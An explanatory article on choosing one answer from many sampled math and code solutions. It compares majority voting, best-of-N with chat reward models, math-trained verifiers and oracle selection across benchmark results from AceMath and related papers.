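# Choosing among sampled math and code solutions: chat reward models, majority voting and execution checks compared

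## What are the ways to choose one solution out of many?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it gives the same text on every run. Sampling picks the next token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. If a model is given the same math or programming problem eight times with sampling, it may return eight different solutions, some correct and some not.

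More attempts mean a better chance that at least one is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave 164 programming problems to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. One version solved 37.7% of them with a single attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, it produced at least one working program for 77.5%. But a user who wants one program needs a way to choose it from the 100. Choosing the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability solved 44.5% of the problems. For another 33%, at least one of the 100 programs worked, but the chosen one did not.

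The solver is the model that writes N solutions for each problem, and the chooser is whatever selects one of them. Many choosers use a reward model, a second model that reads a problem and a proposed solution and outputs a number rating the solution's quality.

### Four rules and one worked example

Suppose a solver attempts one math problem eight times, the correct answer is 15, and a reward model scores the attempts like this:

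| Final answer | Samples | Reward scores | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 15 (correct) | 2 | 0.9, 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the formulas below, x is the problem, yᵢ is the i-th sampled solution, aᵢ is its final answer and r(x, yᵢ) is its reward score. "Argmax" means the option that makes the expression after it largest, and 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in parentheses is true and 0 otherwise.

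Majority voting ignores the scores and returns the most frequent final answer:

argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

In the example, majority voting returns 12, with three votes, which is wrong. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones do. A parser extracts the number after "The answer is", and only that number is counted. The method therefore needs final answers that a parser can compare. Two correct programs seldom match character for character, so voting on programs needs something else to compare. Voting accuracy also has a limit. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that with enough samples, the vote settles on the solver's most probable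 answer. If that answer is 12 in the example, drawing more samples will not correct the result.

Best-of-N ignores the counts and returns the solution with the highest score:

y_j, where j = argmaxᵢ r(x, yᵢ)

That is the only solution ending in 20, with a score of 0.95, and it is wrong too. The reward model was still fairly accurate. There are 12 ways to pair one of the two correct solutions with one of the six incorrect ones, and the correct solution has the higher score in 10 of them, a pairwise accuracy of 83%. Best-of-N failed anyway because it picks the highest-scoring solution, so a single overrated one can make it choose a wrong answer.

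Ties for the top score also make best-of-N selection worse. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which four candidates with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 all get the same top score. Best-of-N then picks one at random, which gives an average quality of about 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best candidate.

Weighted voting uses both counts and scores. Each sample votes for its own final answer, and the vote counts in proportion to the sample's score:

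argmaxₐ Σᵢ r(x, yᵢ) · 1(aᵢ = a)

The weights of the two solutions ending in 15 sum to 1.7, against 1.3 for the three ending in 12 and 0.95 for the one ending in 20, so weighted voting returns 15, the correct answer. Weighting helps only if good and bad solutions get different weights. Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the solver's own length-adjusted probability for the solution and got 74.1% on a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote. The probabilities were so close to one another that weighting had almost no effect.

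An oracle is a chooser with access to the truth: the reference answer for a math problem, or the benchmark's own tests for a program. It succeeds if any sample is correct:

maxᵢ 1(yᵢ is correct)

In the example, an oracle finds a solution ending in 15. For most math questions, an oracle is useful only for measurement, because using one requires already knowing the answer. With code, however, a programmer sometimes has a good set of tests before the program exists, and running them on every candidate comes close to having an oracle.

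The example is contrived so that the rules give different results. On an easy problem, where seven of the eight samples reach the right answer, the choice of rule hardly matters.

### Coverage and the selection gap

Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the samples, which is also the oracle's success rate. Papers on code usually call it pass@k, where k is the number of samples the oracle chooses from.

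The obvious way to measure it is to draw k solutions per problem and see whether any is correct, but that is noisy, since a second batch of k might go the other way. Chen and colleagues drew more solutions than they needed (200 per problem, for values of k up to 100), counted the correct ones, and computed for each problem

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where c of the N samples are correct. They then averaged over problems. C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k solutions out of N, and C(N − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k using only the wrong ones. The fraction is therefore the chance that k solutions picked at random from the batch are all wrong, and one minus the fraction is the chance that at least one is right.

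With the eight samples above, N is 8 and c is 2. For k = 1 the formula gives 25%, the share of correct samples. For k = 4 it gives 1 − 15/70, or 79%. For k = 7 it gives 100%, because only six samples are wrong and any seven must include a correct one. Chen and colleagues showed that a simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/N)^k, is biased. For k = 4 it gives only 68%. It treats each pick as if the earlier ones had been put back, so the same wrong solution can be counted twice, and the result is too low on average over many batches.

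The selection gap is coverage minus the chooser's accuracy. For Codex with 100 samples and the log-probability rule, it was 77.5 − 44.5, or 33 points. A gap of zero would mean that the chooser returned a correct solution whenever the samples included one.

A gap is hard to interpret without its N. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys* that any solver that gives every possible text a nonzero probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples. Coverage therefore tends to rise with N, even if only one in ten thousand samples adds a correct solution, but a chooser's accuracy isn't guaranteed to rise with it.

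### Where the reward scores come from

Two reward models can have nearly the same architecture and differ only in the labels they learned from.

A chat reward model learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt. A person, or a language model standing in for one, marks which reply is better. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability that the preferred reply y⁺ beats the rejected reply y⁻:

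P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the preferred reply scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training raises the preferred reply's score and lowers the rejected one's.

To build such a model, developers usually add a small linear layer to an existing language model, which converts the model's internal state at the last token into one number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) added this layer to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general assistant model, and trained the combined model for a single pass over human preference pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained eight reward models on 26 million pairs using only the Bradley-Terry loss.

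That loss has no term for whether a response is true. A labeler may reward a confident reply that is wrong, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, and the model will learn from that label like any other. Still, chat reward models get some information about correctness from their training data, which includes more than casual conversation, though how much they get is an empirical question. Half the training data of the original Skywork-Reward was math, according to *AceMath* (2024), a paper on math solvers and reward models. The annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2 were instructed to have a language model run the code they labeled and check that it was correct.

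The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes in deriving the loss. The constant doesn't affect best-of-N either, but it can change the result of weighted voting. Adding 1 to all eight scores in the example brings the total for the answer 12 to 4.3 and the total for 15 to 3.7, which changes the weighted vote from right to wrong. Anyone who uses raw Bradley-Terry scores as voting weights is therefore relying on a zero point that training never fixed.

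An outcome reward model scores a whole solution. What makes one math-trained is that its labels come from checking final answers, and what makes one code-trained is that they come from running tests. In the textbook version each solution carries its own label, z = 1 for correct and z = 0 for incorrect, and needs no partner. The model outputs a probability p that the solution is correct, and the loss is

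−[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)]

This output has a natural zero, which suits it to weighted voting. The first math verifiers worked roughly this way. Other developers keep the Bradley-Terry loss and change only the pairs, always using a correct solution as the preferred reply and an incorrect one as the rejected reply. AceMath's developers did this by taking about 350,000 problems, sampling four solutions from each of 14 language models, and marking every solution by comparing its final answer with a reference answer (itself written by another model, GPT-4o mini). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* classifies such a model as strictly a Bradley-Terry model, not an outcome reward model, but much of the literature calls both outcome reward models. For choosing solutions, it is more useful to distinguish the models by the source of their labels.

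When only the final answer is checked, a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning gets the same label as a sound one. A process reward model tries to fix this by learning from labels on each step and scoring every step. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of step label. One records whether the step itself is correct, often as judged by a human expert. The other records how likely the solution is to reach a correct answer from that point, which researchers estimate by having a solver finish the solution many times and counting how often it gets the right answer. The two labels can disagree because a valid step may not help the solver reach the answer.

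A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so choosing between finished solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one number. Common options are the mean and the minimum, while *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the score of the final step. "Best-of-N with a process reward model" can therefore refer to several methods, which may choose different solutions. For example, suppose one solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, and another scores 0.6 on every step. The first wins on the mean (0.67 against 0.6) and on the final step, but loses on the minimum.

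### The benchmarks

Five sets of problems recur in this research. The sizes given here for GSM8K, HumanEval+ and MBPP+ come from *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025).

- GSM8K: grade-school math word problems, 1,319 of them in the test set.
- MATH: harder math problems, often in the form of MATH500, a sample of 500.
- HumanEval+: a refined version of HumanEval, the 164 Python problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex. The original has an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem, a unit test being a short check that runs the program on a fixed input and compares the output.
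- MBPP+: a refined set of 378 short Python tasks.
- LiveCodeBench: contest programming problems, with new ones added over time so that some are newer than a model's training data.

Benchmarks differ widely in how much a chooser can improve on majority voting. AceMath's tests drew eight solutions per problem from a pool written by eight different solvers. On GSM8K, majority voting reached 96.2%, and an oracle that picks a correct solution whenever there is one reached 98.9%, so no chooser could have beaten the vote by more than 2.7 points. On MATH500, the figures were 83.1% and 91.8%, a gap of 8.7 points.

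### What a chooser has to beat

The baseline is to pick a solution at random from the pool. Its expected accuracy is the average share of correct samples, which is 25% in the worked example. If a method does no better than this, its scores contain no usable information about correctness.

Greedy decoding is a harder baseline than a random sample because it often gets more answers right. It is arguably also a fairer one, because it generates one solution instead of N and needs no reward model. *LEDOM* (2025), which scores solutions with a language model that reads text backwards, reports both baselines for a solver called OpenMath2 on MATH500. A random sample was right 56.2% of the time and greedy decoding 64.0%. Choosing the best of 64 samples by the backwards model's score reached 65.0%, a gain of 8.8 points over a random sample but only 1.0 over greedy decoding. A paper that reported only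 the first gain would mislead readers about how much the extra samples and second model helped.

Zhou and colleagues build the greedy baseline into their scale. They give the chooser ten solutions, one greedy and nine sampled, and compute

(accuracy of the chooser − accuracy of greedy) / (accuracy of the oracle − accuracy of greedy)

so that greedy decoding sits at 0 and the oracle at 1. Averaged over math, code and instruction-following tasks, a random pick scored −0.193 and the best reward model 0.113. They also tested ten language models trained to act as judges. Four landed between the random pick and zero: better than chance, and worse than not sampling at all.

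Sampling temperature also affects the random baseline. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 when it had a single attempt and 0.8 when an oracle could pick from 100, since higher temperatures produce more varied solutions. Researchers who want high coverage therefore tend to sample solutions that are individually worse, which makes a random pick easier to beat.

Greedy decoding can be less accurate than ordinary sampling, and for solvers where it is much less accurate, beating it is weak evidence that a selection method works. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) compared the two on two solvers. For Qwen2.5-Math, their average accuracies were within 1.7 points of each other. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which writes much longer chains of reasoning, greedy decoding averaged 12 to 18 points lower because it made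 the model repeat itself endlessly.

Majority voting picks the most common final answer among the same N samples that best-of-N uses, and it needs no second model. It is usually the baseline that is hard to beat. By voting over 40 samples from PaLM-540B, a large Google model, Wang and colleagues raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. A hypothetical reward model that reached 65% by picking from those same 40 samples would beat greedy decoding by more than eight points but still be nine points worse than majority voting. For math, then, a claim that a reward model helps should mean that it helps more than majority voting does.

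For programs there is no equally simple count, and comparisons rely on the other two baselines. *Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation* (2025) measures the room for improvement on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as the oracle's accuracy with ten samples minus that of a random pick. Zhou and colleagues use greedy decoding as the baseline on the same two benchmarks, so the same chooser can look useful compared with a random pick but harmful compared with greedy decoding.

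## Do chat reward models choose better math answers than a majority vote?

Chat reward models chose worse math answers than a majority vote in the most direct test, which NVIDIA published in *AceMath* in December 2024. Its researchers had eight language models each write eight solutions to every problem in seven math and science datasets, for a pool of 64 solutions per problem. They drew eight solutions at random from each pool, checked whether each method's pick was correct, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. Averaging removes most of the luck in which solutions are drawn, but not the luck in which problems the datasets contain.

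Four of the choosers were chat reward models near the top of RewardBench, then the standard leaderboard for reward models. Two are InternLM2 models with 7 and 20 billion parameters. The other two are versions of Skywork-Reward, one built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and one on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The table gives the percentage of problems each chooser got right. Its math-trained column shows the best of NVIDIA's own reward models, which were trained on checked answers.

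| Dataset | Majority vote | InternLM2 7B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork Llama 8B | Skywork Gemma 27B | Math-trained (AceMath 72B) | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.2 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 98.9 |
| MATH500 | 83.1 | 79.0 | 76.5 | 74.2 | 74.9 | 86.7 | 91.8 |
| Minerva Math (undergraduate) | 41.2 | 36.3 | 37.7 | 39.1 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 56.2 |
| Gaokao 2023 (college entrance) | 68.2 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 74.7 | 82.1 |
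| OlympiadBench | 42.7 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 49.2 | 59.0 |
| College Math | 45.0 | 43.9 | 42.6 | 44.6 | 45.5 | 46.8 | 56.4 |
| MMLU STEM | 78.2 | 75.4 | 70.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 87.0 | 96.2 |
| Average | 64.95 | 62.54 | 61.32 | 62.32 | 62.84 | 69.53 | 77.21 |
| Share of headroom won | 0% | −20% | −30% | −21% | −17% | +37% | 100% |

The last row uses Zhou and colleagues' scale but replaces greedy decoding with the majority vote, so the vote is at 0% and the oracle at 100%. The oracle's average is 12.26 points above the vote's, and this headroom is the most that any method of choosing could add. The best chat reward model, Skywork on Gemma, scored 2.11 points below the vote, or −17% of the headroom. The math-trained model scored 4.58 points above the vote, or 37%. Someone who already had the eight solutions would therefore have done better to count answers, which takes almost no compute,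 than to run a 27-billion-parameter chat reward model over them.

The majority vote beats the chat reward model in 27 of the table's 28 comparisons. The exception is College Math, where Skywork on Gemma leads by less than half a point. The same model trails by only 0.01 points on MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and math questions. On GSM8K, all four reward models are within about a point of the vote, but no selection method could have gained much there, since even the oracle is less than three points ahead of the vote.

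Chat reward models trail the majority vote most, on average, on MATH500, where the gap is 4 to 9 points. Skywork on Llama is 9.0 points below the vote on that dataset, while the oracle is 8.7 points above it. Model size makes little difference. The larger InternLM2 model does worse overall than the smaller one, and the larger Skywork model beats the smaller one by only half a point.

### How far to trust the AceMath numbers

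NVIDIA's researchers tested their own reward model on a benchmark they had built, which is a reason for caution about the 37%. It is less of a reason to doubt the chat models' losses to the vote, because a vote is simple arithmetic that nobody had an interest in promoting. Another math-trained model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, also beat the vote, averaging 68.46 and gaining 29% of the headroom.

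The mixed pool is a more serious concern. Someone who samples many solutions normally takes them all from one solver, whereas AceMath's eight could come from eight different ones, each with its own style. A reward model that scores one solver's style highly will tend to pick that solver's answers, right or wrong. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored replies from eight language models to 977 prompts and found a similar bias, with reward models ranking text from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do. Two of AceMath's eight solvers were Llama 3.1 models, so the Skywork model built on Llama may have overrated their solutions. This bias can't be the main cause of its loss on MATH500, though, because the Skywork model built on Gemma lost almost as much (8.2 points against 9.0) and the pool contained no Gemma solutions.

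Half of Skywork-Reward's training data was math, and the other general reward models were also trained on a substantial portion of it, so a lack of math in training doesn't explain the losses either. A chat reward model trained only on conversation might do even worse.

### The same comparison with one solver at a time

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, did not use a mixed pool. They took four solvers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, drew ten samples per MATH500 problem, and compared majority voting with best-of-10 selection under four reward models. Two were chat reward models, ArmoRM and the Llama-based Skywork model, and two were process reward models. For most solvers the gain over voting was under five points, and for Qwen2.5-3B all four reward models did worse than voting.

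They then kept two solvers and the better chat reward model, Skywork, and raised the number of samples to 32. The figures are percentages of problems solved, and the single-attempt column shows each solver's score without choosing among samples.

| Solver | Dataset | Single attempt | Majority vote | Best-of-32, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 78 | 83 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | 46 | 64 | 65 |
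| Qwen2.5-3B | OlympiadBench | 24 | 31 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 85 | 91 | 91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 38 | 57 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OlympiadBench | 11 | 16 | 18 |

In five of the six rows, the reward model and the majority vote are level or nearly so. The two-point lead on OlympiadBench amounts to four problems, since Li and colleagues used 200. In the remaining row, Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, best-of-32 did clearly worse than the vote, solving 47% of the problems compared with 57%.

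Even in that row, choosing by reward score beat a single attempt by nine points, so the Skywork model distinguishes good solutions from bad ones to some extent. But that was less than half the 19-point gain from a majority vote over the 32 samples.

The small differences in the table are unreliable because the results vary a good deal from run to run. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500 with 128 samples, Li and colleagues report 67.8% for best-of-N with Skywork in one place and 63% in another, but 65% for the majority vote in both. They also ran best-of-N with one of the process reward models five times on MATH problems, and the scores ranged from 61% to 70%, with a standard deviation between three and four points. If Skywork's results vary as much, its ten-point loss with Llama is around three standard deviations and probably real, but a one-point difference is too small to show which method is better.

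### Losing on easy problems, winning on hard ones

A tie on average can hide large differences between problems. Li and colleagues sorted the MATH500 problems into five levels by how often Qwen2.5-3B solved each one in ten tries, from level 1 (more than eight times) to level 5 (once or never). They compared the majority vote with Skywork's choice at each level, both over 128 samples. The last column converts the percentage-point difference into a number of problems.

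| Level | Problems | Majority vote | Best-of-128, Skywork | Problems gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 163 | 98.8 | 99.4 | +1 |
| 2 | 83 | 98.8 | 92.8 | −5 |
| 3 | 56 | 80.4 | 69.6 | −6 |
| 4 | 65 | 49.2 | 58.5 | +6 |
| 5 (hardest) | 133 | 5.3 | 17.3 | +16 |
| All | 500 | 65.4 | 67.8 | +12 |

The pattern was similar on 500 GSM8K problems. Compared with majority voting, choosing by reward got 11 fewer problems right on the three easier levels and 14 more on the two harder ones, a net gain of three. On OlympiadBench, the levels between the easiest and the hardest had only 10 to 15 problems each, and choosing by reward did better on some of these levels and worse on others.

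The way the two rules pick an answer makes this pattern likely. If the solver gets a problem right nine times in ten, about 115 of 128 samples are correct and 13 are wrong. The vote is then practically certain to succeed, so the reward model can at best match it. Best-of-128 fails if even one of the 13 wrong solutions outscores all 115 correct ones.

When the solver gets a problem right only one time in twenty, about six of 128 samples are correct. If its wrong attempts often agree with one another, the majority vote returns the popular wrong answer however many samples there are. Best-of-128 can still succeed, because the reward model needs to rank only one of the six correct solutions first. It can't do worse than the vote here, since the vote is always wrong.

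*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measures how often voting fails in this way on questions that are hard for the solver. It uses the 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond rather than math problems. Majority voting hurt on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions for the two families of small models tested. Agreement among samples did not track correctness, and for the weaker model, higher agreement did not mean higher accuracy.

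Part of Li and colleagues' pattern therefore comes from how they sorted the problems. The solver's success rate on a problem largely determines whether the vote gets it right, so sorting by that rate is close to sorting by the vote's success. Almost any method that ignored the vote counts would look worse than the vote on the easy levels, and could not do much worse on the hardest, where the vote is rarely right. The size of the gain on level 5 is more informative. The solver got those problems right at most once in ten tries, so a random pick should succeed no more than about 10% of the time. Skywork's picks succeeded 17.3% of the time, which suggests that its scores carry some information about which solutions are correct, even on problems the solver can barely do.

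Li and colleagues also repeated the comparison with the difficulty labels that come with the MATH dataset, which do not depend on any solver:

| MATH's own level | Majority vote | Best-of-N, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 93 | 86 |
| 2 | 80 | 72 |
| 3 | 76 | 73 |
| 4 | 61 | 62 |
| 5 (hardest) | 37 | 38 |

They take this as a sign that their finding does not depend on the model. It supports only half of it. The losses on easy problems are still there, at seven and eight points on the two lowest levels, but the gains on hard problems have shrunk to a single point, well within the noise. (These figures must also come from a different run from the earlier ones, since a chooser that leads by at most one point on every level can't lead by 2.4 points overall.)

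Problems that a textbook author would call hard are often easy for the solver, and vice versa, so the dataset's difficulty labels don't cleanly separate problems that are easy for the solver from those that are hard for it. The reward model helps on problems where the solver's most common answer is wrong, but people using the solver also can't tell in advance which problems those are.

The split also helps explain why results differ between papers. A chat reward model will look better against the vote when the solver is weak on the problems, and worse when it is strong. AceMath's pool was strong on MATH500, where the vote alone reached 83%, and the chat models did badly there. But solver strength can't explain all the differences. Llama-3.1-8B is weaker than Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500, both on a single attempt and by majority vote, yet Skywork scored ten points below the vote with Llama and no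 lower than the vote with Qwen. Li and colleagues don't explain why.

### Why the leaderboards suggested otherwise

Skywork on Llama scores 96.7% on RewardBench's reasoning problems and ArmoRM scores 97.3%, so before these comparisons there was good reason to expect chat reward models to do well at math. The math part of that benchmark gives the reward model one correct and one incorrect solution and tests only whether it scores the correct one higher.

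*AceMath* compares those results with accuracy on RewardMATH, a benchmark that uses the same MATH500 problems but has ten solutions for each, one correct and nine incorrect. ArmoRM's accuracy is 98.7% on the RewardBench pairs and 20.5% on RewardMATH. The Llama-based Skywork model drops from 96.9% to 22.2%, and the two InternLM2 models drop from about 95% to 34% and 37%. Random choice would be right for 50% of the pairs and 10% of the sets of ten.

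Having to beat nine incorrect solutions instead of one explains only a little of the drop. If ArmoRM won each comparison independently with a probability of 98.7%, it would win all nine 89% of the time, not 20.5%. The two benchmarks also differ in who wrote the solutions. In RewardBench, a person wrote the correct solution and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect one, and the human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed. A reward model could score very well by telling the two kinds of writing apart. In RewardMATH, language models wrote all ten solutions (the correct one is GPT-4's rewrite), so that shortcut is mostly gone. The same is true in best-of-N, where a language model writes every candidate.

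Even a low error rate on pairs can be a problem in best-of-N, because each extra sample is another chance to produce a wrong answer that outscores the correct ones. In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested several leading RewardBench models on GSM8K by comparing the scores of a solver's answers with those of the reference solutions. The best one, a 70-billion-parameter chat reward model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family, gave a wrong answer the higher score in 3.11% of cases. Those cases include the solver's correct answers, which could not produce this error and were presumably the majority. The solver, Llama-3.1-8B, gets 76% of GSM8K right in their tests. If about a quarter of its answers were wrong here too, roughly one wrong answer in eight outscored the reference.

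### Reward models from 2025

Chat reward models have improved since those tests. RewardBench 2 has 183 math questions drawn from what people asked chatbots, each with one correct and three incorrect solutions, so random guessing would score 25%. Malik and colleagues list the original Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B at 62.8% on these questions. Its successor on the same base model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scores 77.6%. Liu and colleagues, who built the successor, also report that it picks the better solution in 89.3% of the math pairs on JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, gets 87.5% on the same pairs.

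Better data is one likely reason, and better base models are another. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models on chat preference data, one built on Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.6% on the math questions, slightly more than one built on the ten times larger Llama 3.1 70B (69.9%). The Qwen models are strong at math for their size, and some of that skill evidently carries over to the reward models built on them. The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 models fit this explanation too, since the one built on Qwen3-0.6B scores 71.6% and the one built on the larger Llama-3.2-1B scores 59.6%.

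None of these benchmarks can show whether the new models beat a vote. With one correct solution among four, a vote either ties, when all four answers differ, or picks a wrong answer, when wrong answers agree. Malik and colleagues did use voting to build the benchmark. They found each question's correct answer by majority vote over samples from several strong models, then checked every item by hand. Liu and colleagues show best-of-N accuracy rising with the number of samples, for all but one of their models on one of five tasks. A rising curve means that the reward model makes some use of extra samples, but voting usually does too, so the two curves have to be compared.

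Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by best-of-16 on seven tasks, including GSM8K and MATH. The models' average scores on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the average accuracy of the answers they chose, and scores on the benchmark's math questions predicted accuracy on the math tasks especially well. It is therefore reasonable to expect Skywork-Reward-V2 to choose better answers than its predecessor.

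The paper ranked the reward models using samples from a fairly weak solver, Tulu 3 8B SFT, after trying Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the finished version of Tulu 3 8B. Those three got so many of their 16 samples right that the results showed little about the reward models. Using a weaker solver was sensible for ranking reward models, but it also made choosing among samples matter more than it would with a better solver on the same problems.

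*Best-of-∞* (2025) directly compared two Skywork-Reward-V2 models with majority voting on GPQA Diamond and AIME, a competition exam for American high-school students with 30 problems a year. The models ranked first and sixth on the RewardBench leaderboard at the time. Each method selected from five samples.

| Test | Majority vote | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 88.1 | 85.4 (Llama 8B) | −2.7 |
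| GPQA Diamond | 70.1 | 68.1 (Llama 8B) | −1.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.1 | 68.4 (Qwen3 8B) | −1.7 |
| AIME 2025 and 2024, first set of samples | 76.7 and 80.0 | 70.6 and 77.3 (Qwen3 8B) | −6.0 and −2.7 |
| AIME 2025 and 2024, second set of samples | 88.8 and 92.9 | 89.4 and 92.7 (Qwen3 8B) | +0.6 and −0.2 |

The vote leads in six of the seven comparisons, but *Best-of-∞* reports non-overlapping error ranges only for the six-point difference. The conditions did not favor the vote, because it needs repeated answers and had only five samples. The GPQA result shows that a question's difficulty depends on the model answering it. Voting hurt small models on most of these same 198 questions, but here it got 70% of them right and did slightly better than both reward models.

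The 2024 finding therefore still holds for the best-ranked chat reward models of 2025, though the evidence is weaker because the tests used only five samples per problem and math exams so short that one problem is worth more than three points. These models roughly match a majority vote or score a few points below it, and none is clearly ahead in any comparison. A larger test would need to run them on AceMath's pool of 64 solutions, where earlier chat reward models lost to the majority vote by two to four points.

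## What does training on checked math answers add?

On AceMath's pool of solutions, the best math-trained reward model averaged 4.6 points above the majority vote, and every chat reward model averaged below the vote. Training on checked answers may explain this gap, but the math-trained models also started from language models that were better at math, and some of their training solutions came from the same solvers that produced the test solutions.

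### The first verifier

The method goes back to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), who introduced it together with the GSM8K problems in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They called their reward model a verifier and built it in three steps:

1. They trained a GPT-3 model on the 7,500 training problems so that it could write worked solutions.
2. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labeled a solution correct if its final answer matched the reference. That gave them about 750,000 labeled solutions without any further human work.
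3. They trained a second GPT-3 model to output the probability that a solution is correct.

At test time, the solver wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the one the verifier scored highest became the answer. This raised accuracy about as much as making the solver 30 times larger.

The solver trained on each problem only twice. Longer training kept improving the accuracy of single attempts but made the 100 attempts at each problem too similar, which lowered coverage.

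With few training problems, the verifier didn't help. Cobbe and colleagues think it memorized the correct answers before it learned any general signs of sound reasoning. They got better results from a verifier that made a prediction after every token than from one that scored only the finished solution. The token-level verifier learned more slowly, but it was still improving when the other had begun to overfit.

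They also found that a small verifier paired with a large solver did much better than a large verifier paired with a small solver. They thought this hinted that the verifier often used "relatively coarse heuristics" to tell one solver's good solutions from its bad ones, and did little real checking. Such a verifier might work much worse on a different solver's solutions.

### AceMath's recipe

*AceMath* drew its training solutions from 14 models, ranging from Llama 2 7B to Qwen2.5 72B. The models produced up to 56 solutions per problem, which a program sorted by final answer.

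Answer-checking programs make mistakes. They may mark an answer of 0.5 wrong because the reference says 1/2, and training on that label would teach the reward model to score a correct solution low. NVIDIA's researchers therefore scored all the solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, Alibaba's math-trained reward model. They drew the examples marked correct from the 14 solutions it scored highest, and the examples marked incorrect from the 14 it scored lowest.

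Two smaller additions covered more styles of solution. Solvers write much shorter solutions when the prompt contains short worked examples, as in the usual MMLU test, so the researchers generated short solutions to 2,000 multiple-choice problems. For 30,000 problems, they also added solutions from their own AceMath solvers, whose output the reward model was meant to judge. After they dropped problems whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect, 356,000 remained, with six solutions each.

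The reward model itself is built on an AceMath solver, and its loss compares every correct solution to a problem with every incorrect one. If k of the six are correct, there are k(6 − k) such pairs, and the loss is

−1 / (k(6 − k)) · Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where the sum runs over all the pairs. This is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to a list. With three correct solutions and three incorrect ones, the model computes six scores and gets nine comparisons out of them. Treating the nine pairs as separate examples would take 18 scores. In NVIDIA's test, training on separate pairs took 3.7 times as long and gave about the same accuracy.

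The researchers then changed one part of the recipe at a time. The table shows how much each change lowered best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over the seven datasets.

| Change | 7B reward model (67.4) | 72B reward model (69.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Start from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math solver instead of AceMath's | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Pick training solutions at random, without the score filter | −0.3 | not reported |
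| Predict correctness directly, without comparing pairs | −0.5 to −0.6 | −0.9 |

Each of these drops in score is under a point, so the result doesn't depend on any one refinement. Every version uses checked answers, solutions from many solvers, and a backbone (the language model a reward model starts from) that is good at math, so the table can't show how much each of those contributes.

More samples helped, though slowly. When the 72B reward model chose among solutions from AceMath's 7B solver, accuracy rose from 72.6% at N = 8 to 74.4% at N = 128. The solver gets about 67% with greedy decoding, so the first eight samples brought more than five points and the next 120 brought fewer than two. (The 2021 verifier got worse only past 400 samples, so a curve that ends at 128 can't rule out a later decline.)

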